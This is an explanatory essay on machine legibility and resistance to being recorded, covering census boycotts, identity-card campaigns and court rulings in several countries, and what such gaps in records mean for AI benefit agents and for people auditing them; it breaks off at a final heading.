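# Resistance to machine legibility and what it means for AI oversight

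## What does it mean for people to be legible to a machine?

Legibility is the degree to which an outside institution can identify, describe and compare people through standard records. The political scientist James C. Scott gave the word this sense in a 1998 book about states. A government that wants to tax, conscript or vaccinate people must first know who they are, where they live and what they own. Machine legibility is the same property when an automated system does the identifying, describing and comparing. Such a system represents people as data fields (a date of birth, a monthly rent), as images, or as behavioural traces such as clicks, card payments and phone locations.

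People have long resisted record-keepers by turning away census-takers, avoiding offices that keep files, and giving false names. This resistance now matters for artificial intelligence because an AI system that makes decisions about people relies on records of them, and so does anyone checking whether it decided well. Both will miss people who stay out of the records.

### Scott's account

In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott set out to explain why states have so often been in conflict with people who move around, such as nomads, runaway slaves, and the homeless. Officials kept trying to make them settle in one place. Scott came to see those efforts as one case of a general project to arrange a population in ways that simplify "taxation, conscription, and prevention of rebellion".

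Surnames are the clearest example. Until at least the fourteenth century most Europeans had no permanent one. Neighbours managed with a given name and, at need, a trade, a hill or a father's name. A tax collector from outside could not manage that way. When Florence tried in 1427 to list its subjects and their wealth, a third of households in the city declared a second name, a fifth in the secondary towns and a tenth in the countryside. Second names grew rarer with distance from the tax office. (The exercise failed, partly because Tuscans resisted it.)

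Permanent surnames took generations to spread in Europe but only years in the Philippines. In 1849 the Spanish governor, Narciso Clavería, ordered Filipinos to take them from an alphabetical catalogue. Each town received a few pages, so whole towns took names beginning with the same letter. Priests and officials could not accept a document under any other name. Clavería wanted a complete list of taxpayers, which might cost 20,000 pesos to make and was supposed to bring in at least 100,000 a year. But the clerks rarely wrote the old names beside the new ones, and so the state, in Scott's phrase, "blinded its own hindsight". Officials afterwards found it exceptionally hard to trace property and tax payments back past the change.

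Standard records usually lose some local knowledge like this and bring some benefit in return. In a 2010 essay for Cato Unbound, an online journal of the libertarian Cato Institute, Scott described a road between Durham and Guilford in Connecticut. People in Durham call it the Guilford Road and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, so each name shows the people who use it where the road goes. But several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, and an ambulance dispatcher sending help to a crash needs to know which one it is. The state's name, Route 77, is much better for that purpose, although it doesn't show residents where the road leads.

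Scott compares state records to abridged maps, which keep only what interests the official. He describes the facts in these records as serving an official purpose, written down, static, aggregate, and standardised so that officials can compare one person with another. The records also change what they describe, because courts and offices act on documents. An error in a record can count for more, and last longer, than a true fact that nobody reported.

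Legibility is not evil in itself. Scott argues that the great planned disasters also required an overconfident faith in rational design, an authoritarian state, and a society too weak to resist. His starkest example is a map that Amsterdam's statistics office drew in 1941, under Nazi occupation, with one dot for every ten Jews. The map helped guide the round-up of the city's Jews. Scott adds that the same knowledge could in principle have been used to feed them.

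### Whom does illegibility protect?

Scott concedes that an illegible society hinders welfare as much as it hinders plunder. The economist J. Bradford DeLong, replying in Cato Unbound, made the point much more forcefully with an example from the late Roman Empire. In 542 the emperor Justinian complained that landlords were hiring soldiers away from the army to work on their estates. Anoup, a tenant of one such landlord, Flavius Apion, had lost his cattle and borrowed 15 gold coins. He wrote to beg for mercy and called himself a slave, although he was legally free. The emperor's inability to see what went on in the countryside did not evidently help Anoup, and it left him under Apion's control. DeLong answers "perhaps" and "sometimes" to the idea that local arrangements shield people from a blundering state.

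This objection seems right, and it still applies today. A tenant who pays cash without a written agreement is invisible to the council, so her landlord can raise the rent without any official knowing. But DeLong's example also weakens the objection, because Apion had headed Justinian's own bureaucracy and might have handled any better records himself. DeLong also grants that a state with a clear view of society cannot protect people from its own periods of terror.

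Two other contributors to Cato Unbound defended standardisation for different reasons. The economist Donald Boudreaux said that US Social Security numbers let lenders who don't know each other lend to one another's customers with some confidence. Timothy B. Lee, who writes on technology policy, distinguished standards from compulsion, noting that internet addresses are thoroughly standardised but people adopted them because they were useful, and users can go online without saying who they are. Scott largely accepted this but replied that coercion comes in degrees. He placed language at the mild end, as a standard that speakers mostly make for themselves, and ethnic categories at the harsh end. Dutch officials in colonial Java, for example, defined a group as "Chinese" and governed it separately until the label became a lived identity.

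### Counting, recognising and following

A census counts people. The census-taker needs to record each person once, in the right category, and can discard the names once the total is done. An identity system is for recognising people, so each person who is checked must match exactly one entry. Surveillance follows people by linking events over time, such as payments, journeys and searches, sometimes without a name attached. People resist these kinds of legibility by different means, but one register can serve all three. Clavería's register was meant to supply statistics, fix each taxpayer's identity and expose "unauthorized migrations".

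### What a system needs before it can act on a person

Housing Benefit is a British payment that helps people on low incomes with their rent. Local councils run it, using data from the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP). They processed 110,000 new claims in the first three months of 2026, according to the department's bulletin for councils, *LA Welfare Direct 8/2026 lite* (2026). A hypothetical AI agent could handle a claim from the first call to the payment, and parts of such an agent already exist. DigiStaff (2026), a supplier to councils, offers software that opens a claim for help with council tax when notice of another benefit arrives. The DWP has also sought a conversational AI agent to route benefit calls, at a cost of up to £23.4 million, according to TechRadar's *UK Government department to use AI in benefits claims*.

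Suppose the claimant is a retired woman who rents a flat. The agent first has to identify her by matching the caller to one entry in government records. Next it has to describe her in the terms the rules use: rent, pension, savings, and who else lives there. Fixed rules settle the award, but the agent also has to predict which claims probably contain a mistake and need an officer's attention. Then it has to reach her with a letter and a payment. Finally, it has to learn whether the award was right and whether she kept the flat, because otherwise nobody can correct the agent's errors.

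| Step | Record missing | Record wrong | Record withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify | No match, so the claim stops | The agent opens someone else's file | She will not give her number, so the claim stops |
| Describe | She has no tenancy agreement and cannot prove her rent | An old pension figure leads to over- or underpayment | She will not say who lives with her, and the agent cannot fix the amount |
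| Predict | Few past claims resemble hers, so the estimate is poor | Officers' past mistakes become the pattern | The agent may treat the gap as a sign of fraud |
| Reach | She has no bank account to pay into | A request for proof goes to her old flat and the claim lapses | She gives no phone number, so the agent cannot ask a question |
| Learn the outcome | She gives up, and the file shows only a closed claim | A miscoded closure makes a bad refusal look correct | She ignores the follow-up survey |

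A wrong pension figure can pass through every step without raising an alarm, whereas a missing number stops the claim where somebody may notice. This is presumably why the DWP, in *LA Welfare Direct 2/2026* (2026), reminded councils to take each claimant's actual new pension amount from its data feed, and warned that adding a flat percentage to the old amount may produce incorrect awards.

Missing and withheld records usually appear in the data as the same blank field. From that field, the agent cannot tell whether a woman has no tenancy agreement or would rather not show it, though the two cases need different responses.

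### Do traces replace records?

Scott's officials had to standardise the world before they could read it. A machine learning model can instead infer information from whatever data people leave behind. *Meaning Is Not A Metric* (2025) makes an optimistic case that language models could make human meaning and cultural context legible at scale, where states had to rely on standard metrics. In *Seeing Like a Data Structure* (2024), Raghavan and Schneier agree that people no longer have to create legibility by hand, since AI tools can take in raw data. But they call the result "a semblance of legibility", which is approximate and which the person in charge often cannot read.

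*Seeing Like a Platform* (Törnberg and Uitermark, 2025) places the change in a longer history. Industrial-age planners treated society as a machine to build from blueprints, while those who run digital platforms treat it as something alive, to herd and nudge. In an interview about the book, Törnberg said that this newer picture is close to the one Scott preferred and has its own blind spots (Hendrix, 2025).

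Scott's five traits are a fair way to judge how much has changed. Traces are not static, since firms collect them continuously. They need not be aggregate either, because a firm can follow one person for years. They also reduce the need for standard categories. But a platform still records what serves its own purposes, and it cannot use what it has not recorded.

Traces such as clicks and purchases also need an identifier to tie them to a person. Fourcade and Healy (2017), in *Seeing like a market*, a study of how firms score and sort customers, argue that in large societies long-term data on individuals depends on the state. Their main American example is the Social Security number. The government introduced it in the 1930s to track earnings for one programme. The tax authority adopted it in the early 1960s, banks had to collect it from 1970, and the credit-reporting system developed around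 it. The poorest people, who mostly use cash, are still left out of the most advantageous scoring schemes but remain targets of the most harmful surveillance.

Evidence on how well traces describe people is mixed. In a 2019 Pew survey that Rinehart (2024) cites in *James C. Scott, Legibility, and the Omnipresence of Tech*, 13% of Facebook users said the company's advertising categories described them very accurately, 46% said somewhat accurately, 27% felt misrepresented, and 11% had no categories. The figures are old, and they measure whether people recognised themselves, not whether the advertising worked. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, is a closer parallel to the benefit claim. It found that language models could trace themes through caseworkers' notes but could not correctly pick out the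 notes that bore on a family's goals, especially in complex cases. Newer models may well do better, but they would still depend on a caseworker having written the note.

The claim is about half right. The housing agent could read a photograph of a handwritten rent book, which an older system could not, and this helps it describe people and perhaps predict what they will do. But it still depends as much as ever on standard records to match the rent book to one particular woman, send money to an account in her name, and learn the outcome, which it has to record in the same terms as everyone else's.

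Traces share an old weakness of records, which is that people change their behavior in response to them. Scott recounts that when France taxed houses by the number of doors and windows, peasants built homes with as few openings as possible. Raghavan and Schneier report that Amazon drivers hung smartphones in trees to trick the company's system.

### Two kinds of oversight

An AI system can oversee people, as when the housing agent compares a tenant's declared savings with bank data and flags a mismatch. Auditors, regulators, courts, the council's officers and tenants may also oversee the agent by checking its decisions and trying to correct them.

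In AI safety writing, "legibility" often refers to the machine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the word for the principle that people should be able to understand an AI agent's plans, choice of tools and intermediate reasoning. *How to Count AIs* (2026) applies Scott's idea to the agents themselves, which the state cannot yet reliably tell apart or hold liable. Both papers reverse the direction of Scott's concept, but the original is still needed, because an auditor who can follow every step of the housing agent's reasoning still has to find out what the tenant's rent actually was.

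*A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) presents a system for testing whether decisions on food benefits in California complied with the law. The test needed the agency's explanation, the outcome and the facts about the applicant. The original case files were not available, so the researchers reconstructed these elements from published appeal decisions. The test therefore misses anyone who was unlawfully refused benefits and did not appeal, and the agency's own count of its mistakes may miss them too. *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb* (2026) identifies this kind of dependence on records as one condition of a "legibility trap": where accountability rests on documentation, an agency can account only for what it has recorded.

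### How people resist

Refusal means openly declining to supply information or to enrol, as when the tenant tells the council she will not hand over her bank statements. Avoidance means staying away from places, services or institutions that keep records, so she might never claim. Falsification means deliberately supplying wrong or incomplete information, for instance by leaving a working son off the form. Obfuscation means adding misleading or useless data to make the true data harder to use. For example, a person might run random searches to spoil an advertiser's profile of her.

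Evasion means avoidance, falsification or obfuscation, which people mostly practise without announcing it. Withdrawal means any refusal or avoidance that leaves a person out of the data. A council can count the refusals it receives but has no list of the people who never applied.

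## How have people resisted being counted?

Census boycotts leave better evidence than most resistance to record-keeping because a census office, unlike a council waiting for benefit claims, usually knows which addresses have not responded.

British suffragettes organised a census boycott in 1911, arguing that women who could not vote should refuse to be counted. *Filling Out a Census Has Always Been a Political Act* (Whitby, 2020) describes how Emily Wilding Davison hid from the census-takers in a cupboard in the Houses of Parliament. The police held her briefly the next morning, and somebody filled in a census form in her name. Whitby cites an estimate by the historians Jill Liddington and Elizabeth Crawford that another 3,000 to 4,000 people boycotted the census more successfully. Some of them returned forms containing only a message of dissent. Later governments also filled in entries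 for missing people without their involvement, as happened with Davison.

### The Netherlands, 1971

The Dutch census of 1971 was the first that the national statistics office, CBS, planned to process by computer. Respondents coloured in their answers, and optical readers fed the marks into a Philips machine. Each form had a name and address on its cover because the office wanted to correct the answers against the population register. Around the same time, a government committee published plans for a central register with a number for every resident.

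*Census forms burned in the street*, CBS's own history of the affair, gives a leading role to a Committee for Census Vigilance founded in September 1970. Its members thought the questions about belief, disability and income were too personal, objected to forms that carried names, and called computers "people-sorting machines". They also thought the count was unnecessary because the population registers already held excellent data and a sample would do, an argument somewhat at odds with their fear of registration. The journalist Martin van Amerongen recalled how well the same registers had worked for the German occupiers.

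By January 1971, 25 organisations were calling for a boycott. Protesters burned forms in the street, and campaigners urged people to telephone members of parliament with questions about their private lives. A humanist youth centre sold yellow stars bearing the national emergency number. The director of CBS told a public meeting that the unrest was the audience's own fault, which made matters worse. In February the economics minister promised that details about vulnerable groups would be removed from the files after six months, and that the children of Jews and Resistance fighters would not face prosecution if they refused.

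The office had no answers from almost 300,000 people, or 2.3% of the population. Just over 23,000 of them, or 0.2% of the population, had refused. Most of the rest had not been at home. Some may have gone out on purpose, but the figures cannot show how many. Municipalities then filled the gaps from their registers, so the boycott hardly affected the headcount. The results were good enough for almost everything except occupation and religion, which the registers did not record reliably. Religion was one of the subjects the committee had thought too personal to ask about.

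The Dutch had so much trouble agreeing on privacy protections that they postponed their 1981 census indefinitely, according to *Only Sheep Let Themselves Be Counted*, Frohman's (2012) history of the West German census boycotts.

### West Germany, 1983

The West German parliament approved a census law in March 1982 without controversy. A year later some 400 local groups were organising a boycott. The movement took off in Hamburg, at a meeting about personnel software where one woman mentioned that she had been summoned to work as a census-taker. Its slogan, "Politicians ask – but citizens do not answer!", came from a peace group that resented official silence about the location of nuclear missiles.

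The questions were rather dull, and the government had dropped many of the more intrusive ones from the 1970 census. People were alarmed instead by section 9 of the law, which governed who could see the answers. Local officials could use census data to correct the population register, and ministries could receive individual records without names. Critics said a computer could easily restore the names by matching the records with files the police or the tax office already held.

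The law promised that officials would not use the answers against anyone. But if an official learned from the census that a man registered in West Berlin to escape the draft really lived in Hamburg, it was not clear how the official could disregard this. Munich offered census-takers a bonus for finding unregistered residents, and doubled it for foreigners. Using data for purposes other than the one that justified collecting it is usually called function creep, and in this case the legislature had written it into the law in advance.

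The government treated the boycott as a police matter. Police closed information stands and confiscated leaflets, and prosecutors charged people with calling on others to break the law. But opposition went well beyond the radical left. In a survey for the interior ministry that autumn, 45% of respondents, and 31% of those who supported the governing conservatives, disagreed that everyone should complete the form. The court challenge came from two liberal lawyers, Maja Stadler-Euler and Gisela Wild, and a young conservative, Gunther von Mirbach. The Federal Constitutional Court suspended the census two weeks before it was due to start. All the judges agreed that the data-sharing rules raised serious questions, and they voted five to three to stop the whole census instead of only the data sharing.

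### The right to informational self-determination

The Federal Constitutional Court's final ruling, *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), established a right to "informational self-determination", meaning that people may in principle decide whether to disclose their personal data and how others may use it.

Once officials can use computers to link files, the court reasoned, no piece of information is insignificant, because a harmless fact may reveal a great deal when combined with another record. People then lose track of who knows what about them. A woman who suspects that the authorities record who attends a demonstration, and that the record could harm her later, may stay at home. On this argument, harm can occur even if nobody ever misuses the record. In the passages that Frohman translates, the court treated her staying away as a loss to democracy as well as to her,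 because a free political order depends on citizens who are willing to take part.

In earlier rulings, German courts had mostly asked whether a question intruded on a protected private sphere. The interior ministry argued that the census questions did not, and under the old test it might well have won. The new right also covers what happens to an answer after a person gives it.

However, the court did not make people the owners of their data. The state may still compel an answer if an overriding public interest requires it, a clear law authorises it, the demand is proportionate, and there are safeguards against abuse. For statistics, the court did not require a single narrow purpose, because a statistical office cannot specify every use of a census in advance. It required other protections instead, such as making the data anonymous as early as possible.

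The judges therefore upheld the census questions, which the protesters still had to answer, but limited how the state could use the answers. They struck down the comparison with the registers and most of the transfers to other authorities, but upheld data sharing with researchers.

### Refusing the form or falsifying it

The government passed a new law in 1985 and scheduled the census for May 1987. Two months beforehand, West Berlin had found 5,000 of the 20,000 census-takers it needed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *West Germany Can’t Count on Citizenry at Census Time*. In a trial census in Stuttgart the year before, about 40% of people had refused to cooperate fully. By the end of April there were about 1,000 boycott groups.

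The boycott's supporters disagreed about tactics. Those who favoured a "hard" boycott wanted people to withhold their forms and hand them in at collection points run by the movement. A large public tally would prove that the census had failed and encourage people who were afraid to refuse alone. Many members of the Green party, which had the only nationwide organisation, preferred a "soft" boycott. They wanted people to delay, obstruct and give false answers plausible enough to pass the census office's checks, hoping that enough bad data would make the results unusable. Petra Kelly, a prominent Green, sent her local office 125 questions that she wanted answered before she decided about her form.

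These approaches interfered with each other because open refusal relied on being seen, while falsification worked only if officials didn't notice it. Hardliners complained that soft boycotters had agreed in principle to answer the state's questions, and that officials could now target the remaining refusers one by one.

The state responded more harshly than in 1983. Cities fined boycotters. In Rhineland-Palatinate alone, police carried out at least 150 raids on flats, offices and print shops. The country's highest prosecutor argued that 10,000 marks would not be too high a fine for one protest-related misdemeanour, because the boycott might lead to terrorism. State police forces also entered boycotters in the national police computer, which gave those who had boycotted the census for fear of police files reason to feel vindicated. Alfred Einwag, the federal privacy commissioner, examined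 a file of 21,000 names and found that more than half were there for minor property damage, which included snipping the code number off a census form. He concluded that about three-quarters of the names should not have been in the system without other evidence against them.

By autumn the fines were weakening the movement, and in October the constitutional court declined to hear further complaints. In spring 1988 most cities reported a boycott rate below 1%. The law let officials take data on the remaining boycotters from the population registers, so the interior minister was technically correct when he announced that nearly everyone had taken part.

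That rate covers people who openly did not cooperate, but not those who returned forms with false answers. A soft boycotter who made up her working hours and her journey to work was counted as cooperative if her answers were plausible. To catch her, officials would have needed a second source to check them against. The registers did not record how she travelled to work, and the court had struck down the 1983 plan to compare even basic census details, such as addresses, with them.

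The fines may also have made falsification more common, because they gave people a reason to return the form but no reason to fill it in honestly if nobody could detect false answers. Refusal fell from 40% in the Stuttgart trial to under 1%, which could mean that the government persuaded people, that it frightened them into telling the truth, or that many refusers became falsifiers. The evidence doesn't show which. The Bavarian Greens reported that most boycotters had ended up completing the form "in one way or another", which hints at falsification but is too vague to support an estimate of how much occurred.

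False answers are easy to see in census results only when people want others to notice them. Someone who falsely claimed to be a Methodist, for example, would go undetected. In 2001 an internet campaign encouraged people in several countries to give their religion as Jedi, after the *Star Wars* films. More than 400,000 did so in the United Kingdom, as Whitby reports, and statistical offices could do little except issue warnings.

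### Avoiding a tax, and boycotting an ethnic count

Britain's 1991 census missed about a million people, or 2% of the population, without any comparable boycott campaign. One suspected cause is the poll tax, a new local tax charged per head. Many people wrongly believed that officials would use the census forms to help list who had to pay, so those already avoiding the tax may have avoided the census too. The census reached only about 80% of men aged 25 to 29 in London and other big cities. Overall, Britain missed about the same share of people as the Netherlands had in 1971, but it had no population register from which to fill in their details.

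In North Macedonia, the dispute over the 2021 census was about ethnicity. Before the count, the main opposition party said that the governing party and its ethnic Albanian coalition partners had agreed the results in advance. A smaller party, The Left, openly led a boycott, and an informal movement called "Don't Open the Door" urged people to ignore the census-takers. The state took data on 132,260 people, 7.2% of the recorded population, from administrative sources. Not all of these people were boycotters, because the pandemic also disrupted the count. The head of the statistics office called the census a success, and the European Commission welcomed the results.

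But the administrative data contained nothing on ethnicity, language or religion, so the state could use them to correct the total but not the breakdown that people were fighting over. Judging by where the missing people lived, opposition leaders claimed that over 90% of them were ethnic Macedonians. If so, the boycott lowered the recorded number of Macedonians, which critics of the census feared would be too low.

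Answering a census can sometimes be a better protest than refusing to, as it was in occupied Luxembourg. In 1941 the German authorities held a census there to demonstrate that the inhabitants were German by nationality, language and ethnicity. The resistance asked people to reply "Luxembourgish" to all three questions. Early counts showed that over 95% had done so, and the occupiers halted the census. This worked because the authorities wanted one particular answer and nearly everyone gave another, which is uncommon.

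### Counting without asking

In a register-based census, a statistics office compiles the count from existing administrative records, so there is no questionnaire to refuse. The Netherlands has never returned to the traditional census. It combines registers with sample surveys instead, roughly as the Committee for Census Vigilance had suggested.

Germany took longer to give up the full count. At a parliamentary hearing in 1985, virtually every expert said that smaller sample surveys could not reliably replace it. But the 1983 ruling had required the government to look for alternatives before any future census, and by the mid-1990s the government had tentatively decided to abandon the full count. In 2011 officials took population figures from local registers, added records from the federal employment agency, and worked out who lived together from shared addresses and other data.

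There was surprisingly little protest. One explanation Frohman reports is that officials interviewed only a small part of the population while computers did most of the counting behind the scenes, so fewer people felt that the census affected them. Frohman also thinks people had become less afraid of computers. Both are plausible, but the first is uncomfortable. The boycotters of 1983 had objected above all to the linking of census data with other official records, yet a census made largely by linking official records caused much less trouble because so few people had to be interviewed.

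Cost is another reason to replace a census. In June 2025 New Zealand's statistics minister, Shane Reti, announced the end of the five-yearly census. From 2030 the country would rely mainly on tax, education enrolment and health data, among other sources, with a smaller annual survey, according to 1News' *Five-yearly census to be scrapped* (2025). Reti said a full count in 2028 was heading towards NZ$400 million, while the government had set aside NZ$227 million for the new approach. These sums may not cover the same things, so the saving is hard to judge. In Newstalk ZB's *NZ census scrapped as govt moves to monthly inflation figures*, the acting head of the statistics agency also blamed falling response rates, so people who didn't answer surveys had helped make the case for relying less on them.

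Stats NZ's *Response to the Future Census Independent Evaluation Panel Report* records that the independent panel recommended a slower change, with one last large census survey in 2028 before a move to continuous sampling. The government's bill skipped the 2028 count and put the next census in 2030, to allow time to improve the administrative data.

Critics doubted that the result would be a census at all. The New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties' *Submission* objected that the bill would replace what ordinary people understand by the word with calculations on government data. The New Zealand Initiative's *The census that counts more by counting less*, a sarcastic piece from a think tank, pointed out that administrative records follow individuals and do not show who lives together in a household. (Germany's attempt to infer households from addresses is one answer, though presumably an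 imperfect one.)

The bill passed its first reading by April 2026 but then stalled. Because the census helps to determine electoral boundaries, changing it requires the support of three-quarters of MPs, and the Labour and Green parties refused to support the bill. interest.co.nz's *Government census changes on hold after Labour pulls support* (2026) quotes Labour's complaint that too many important questions remained unanswered. The statistics agency had said that by August 2026 it would be too late to run a normal census in 2028, according to a news report quoted in *We may have a census after all* (Farrar, 2026). But the law still required one that month, and a former head of the agency thought it could be done despite the lack of money.

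Other countries are moving more slowly. On the day of New Zealand's announcement, RNZ (2025) reported that England and Wales had looked as though they might abandon the questionnaire too, but that the UK's statistics authority had recommended a traditional census for 2031. Australia still surveys its whole population every five years and is considering combining a survey with records for 2031, according to Stats NZ's *Next Census Cabinet and Legislative approach* (2025).

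A state that stops asking people also gives up an independent check on its registers. According to figures Frohman takes from the newspaper *Die Zeit*, the register put West Berlin's population at 1,881,000 before the 1987 census, and the census put it at 2,041,000. A census compiled from the register would have repeated the register's error, and planners of schools and housing would have had no second number to compare it with. A benefits system run by AI would have the same problem. If a tenant is missing from the registers, the system will probably miss her, and a census built from those registers will not reveal the omission.

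Registers don't end evasion either. In the 1980s many West Germans deliberately registered in more than one place, partly because some states had more generous rules on unemployment assistance. One professor later admitted to having been registered in five cities at once, which a door-to-door census might have detected.

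## How have people resisted identity systems?

A census takes place every five or ten years, but an identity document or number is tied to one named person, and a police officer, an employer or a clinic receptionist can ask for it at any time. Refusing a census form risks a fine, but a person who refuses an identity number may immediately be unable to start a job or collect a food ration. Different offices can also use the number to link their files on a person, which was what the German census boycotters had feared most.

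This is probably why identity systems have tended to provoke stronger resistance than counts, although they don't always provoke it. *Managing digital identity* (2026), a review by the UK's public spending watchdog, the National Audit Office, reports that Estonia and Singapore have compulsory digital identities that people use for both public and private services. It concludes that in countries with no history of compulsory identity systems, a system's success depends on people finding it useful and wanting to use it.

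### Certificates and passes in South Africa

In August 1906 the government of the Transvaal, a British colony that is now part of South Africa, published a draft law requiring Indians to register, give fingerprints and carry a certificate. Police could demand the certificate in the street. Mohandas Gandhi, then a lawyer in Johannesburg, later said they could also enter homes to inspect it. That September about 3,000 people met in a Johannesburg theatre and swore to go to prison rather than register. A version of the law took effect in 1907, but by the end of November only about 500 of the colony's perhaps 13,000 Indians had registered.

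Refusal on that scale led the government to negotiate. In January 1908 Gandhi, from jail, agreed with the colonial secretary, Jan Smuts, that Indians would register voluntarily. Gandhi believed Smuts had promised to repeal the law in return. Most Indians in the colony then registered, but Smuts did not repeal the law. On 16 August 1908 a crowd burned about 2,000 registration certificates in a cauldron outside a Johannesburg mosque.

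The fire made the refusal public but did little damage to the register, because the registrar still had the application forms and a court had refused to make him return them. A second act that year kept registration going. The voluntary agreement had therefore harmed the campaign considerably, since it gave the government records it had failed to get by threats.

Pass laws controlled where Black South Africans could live and work. The Natives (Abolition of Passes and Co-ordination of Documents) Act of 1952 replaced their various passes with a single "reference book" containing a photograph and a record of employment and tax. In August 1956 about 20,000 women marched to the government buildings in Pretoria to protest against having to carry the books, as men already did.

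On 21 March 1960 the Pan Africanist Congress, a liberation movement, asked people to leave their passes at home and offer themselves for arrest. If enough had done so, the police and courts could not have coped. At Sharpeville police fired on the crowd and killed 69 people, by the official count. The government suspended arrests for pass offences but resumed them within two weeks, and banned the Pan Africanist Congress and the African National Congress. Women had to carry pass books from 1963, and the pass laws lasted until 1986.

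Mass refusal led to negotiations in the Transvaal and a brief suspension in 1960, but it ended neither system. In both cases, almost none of the people who refused could vote.

### Wartime registers

The German occupiers got names, addresses and religious affiliations from the Dutch population registers, a use that still worried the census protesters of 1971. In 1941 Jacob Lentz, the Dutch official who ran the national inspectorate of registers, introduced an identity card that was exceptionally hard to forge. Officials stamped a J on the cards of Jews. Checking a card against the register could expose even a good forgery.

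Resistance groups therefore attacked the registers themselves. On 27 March 1943 a group dressed as policemen, led by the artists Willem Arondeus and Gerrit van der Veen, blew up part of Amsterdam's registry and set it on fire. Sympathetic firemen did further damage with their hoses. By the usual estimate, the attack destroyed about 15% of the records. The Germans shot twelve of the men involved. In April 1944, at the resistance's request, British aircraft bombed the Kleykamp villa in The Hague, which held duplicate identity records for the whole country. The raid killed about 60 people, many of them office staff, and destroyed perhaps half of the files.

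Historians can document this damage, but they cannot say how many people it saved, since nobody recorded which identity checks failed because a file had burned. Deportations from the Netherlands began in July 1942, and most of the Jews whom the Germans deported had been taken before the raid on The Hague. The attacks presumably made forged cards safer for people already in hiding.

It is also hard to tell how much the registers contributed to the killing. About three-quarters of the Jews in the Netherlands died, compared with about a quarter of those in France, and explanations of the gap often include the quality of Dutch records. But Belgium also kept population registers, and about 40% of the Jews there died. The three countries also differed in how the Germans governed them and in how easily people could hide or flee.

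The French case is less clear. René Carmille, an army official, ran the wartime statistical service and introduced punch-card files and a personal number that became the French social security number. He also belonged to a resistance network and used his files to prepare a secret mobilisation of former soldiers. The Germans arrested him in 1944, and he died in Dachau the next year. In *IBM and the Holocaust* (2001), the journalist Edwin Black argued that Carmille sabotaged a 1941 survey by ensuring that his machines never processed column 11, which asked about Jewish descent.

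Historians who examined the service on behalf of the French statistics office in the 1990s found no sign that its punch cards had been used in the round-ups. That is consistent with Black's account of sabotage, but also with the service being slow and overstretched. Even if the sabotage was real, Paris police did not need the cards. They used a paper index compiled from an earlier registration, in which about 150,000 Jews had come forward as the law required.

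### Killed by politics: Australia and Britain

In 1985 the Australian government proposed the Australia Card, a numbered card that residents would need for banking, tax, health care and benefits. About two-thirds of the public supported the idea at first. The Senate blocked the bill twice. Prime Minister Bob Hawke called an election over the deadlock in 1987, won, and brought the bill back. By then people had started to read what the bill required, and large crowds rallied against it.

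A retired public servant, Ewart Smith, then noticed that the scheme could not start without regulations that the Senate could veto on its own. The government dropped the scheme in September 1987. The technical flaw prompted the decision, but the government might well have fought on if the public had supported it.

Ministers then expanded the use of the tax file number, an existing identifier, and from 1990 officials used it to match tax records with benefit records. Australians never had to carry a card, but the government still did much of the data-matching the card was meant to support. Parliament also passed a Privacy Act in 1988, which gave people some new legal protection.

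Britain has dropped identity cards more than once. The government issued them in 1939 for three purposes, and by 1950 officials were using them for 39. That year a motorist, Clarence Willcock, refused to show his card to a policeman and was convicted. The appeal judges upheld his conviction but criticised the police for demanding cards routinely. The government abolished the cards in 1952.

A British act of 2006 introduced a new identity card and a National Identity Register, partly to help employers check immigration status. Campaigners collected pledges from people who would refuse to register. According to the National Audit Office, the government issued fewer than 15,000 cards before a new coalition cancelled the scheme, so the pledges were never tested on a large scale. Parliament passed the repeal in December 2010, and officials destroyed the register early the next year.

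### Cut back by the courts: India, Kenya and Jamaica

Aadhaar, India's identity system, gives each person a 12-digit number linked to a photograph, ten fingerprints and two iris scans. Enrolment began in 2010 and was officially voluntary. K. S. Puttaswamy, a retired judge, challenged the system in 2012, and from 2013 the Supreme Court issued interim orders that nobody should suffer for not having a number. But officials kept linking the number to welfare payments, tax returns, bank accounts and phone contracts.

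The case produced two major rulings. In 2017 nine judges held unanimously that the Indian constitution protects privacy as a fundamental right. In 2018, when more than a billion people had enrolled, a bench of five upheld Aadhaar by four to one. The majority struck down the compulsory links to bank accounts and mobile phones and the provision letting private companies demand the number by contract. They also said that schools could not require it for admission, but they let the government keep requiring it for welfare benefits and income tax. The dissenting judge, D. Y. Chandrachud, would have struck down the whole act, partly because the government had passed it as a money bill to bypass the upper house.

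India's Parliament let banks and phone companies use Aadhaar again in 2019, this time with the customer's consent. The National Audit Office notes that, after data breaches, users also gained the option of giving a temporary token instead of their Aadhaar number.

The judges left the number compulsory for welfare, where refusing it harms poor people most. Big Brother Watch (2026), a British campaign group, points to deaths in India after officials denied people subsidised grain because they had no number or the system could not read their fingerprints. The group is an advocate and does not establish how common such cases are. An experiment in the state of Jharkhand gives better evidence on that question.

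In 2019, Kenya's government tried to enrol everyone in a new database under a number called Huduma Namba. Those who sued included Nubians, a minority whose members already had trouble getting ordinary identity cards. They objected partly because they feared the new system would make their exclusion permanent. In an interim order, the High Court let registration continue but barred the government from making it compulsory or tying services to it. More than 36 million people registered within weeks, which suggests that many did not expect it to stay optional.

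Kenya's High Court ruled in January 2020 that the government could not collect DNA or GPS coordinates for its Huduma Namba identity system, and that it needed a proper legal framework before going further. In October 2021 another judge quashed the rollout of Huduma cards because officials had not first assessed the risks to people's data. A new government abandoned Huduma Namba and in 2023 introduced a different number, Maisha Namba, which was soon challenged in court too.

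The Jamaican ruling was the most complete. A 2017 act would have required every resident to enrol and give biometric data or face a criminal penalty. In April 2019 three judges unanimously struck down the whole act, and the chief justice drew heavily on Chandrachud's dissent. In 2021 Parliament passed a new identity law that kept the idea of a national identity number but made enrolment voluntary and removed the threat of prosecution.

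### Two Swiss votes

In March 2021, 64.4% of Swiss voters rejected a law that would have let private companies issue an electronic identity (e-ID), with the state checking the companies. Opponents mostly accepted that an e-ID could be useful, but wanted the state to issue it.

The government's second version changed the parts that people had disliked. The state would issue the e-ID, which would be optional and free. The data would be stored on the holder's own phone, and she could prove one fact, such as being over 18, without showing the rest. Opponents forced another referendum in September 2025, and this time 50.4% voted yes. The redesign turned a heavy defeat into a narrow win, but nearly half of voters still rejected a system that met most of the earlier objections.

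### Britain again, 2025 to 2026

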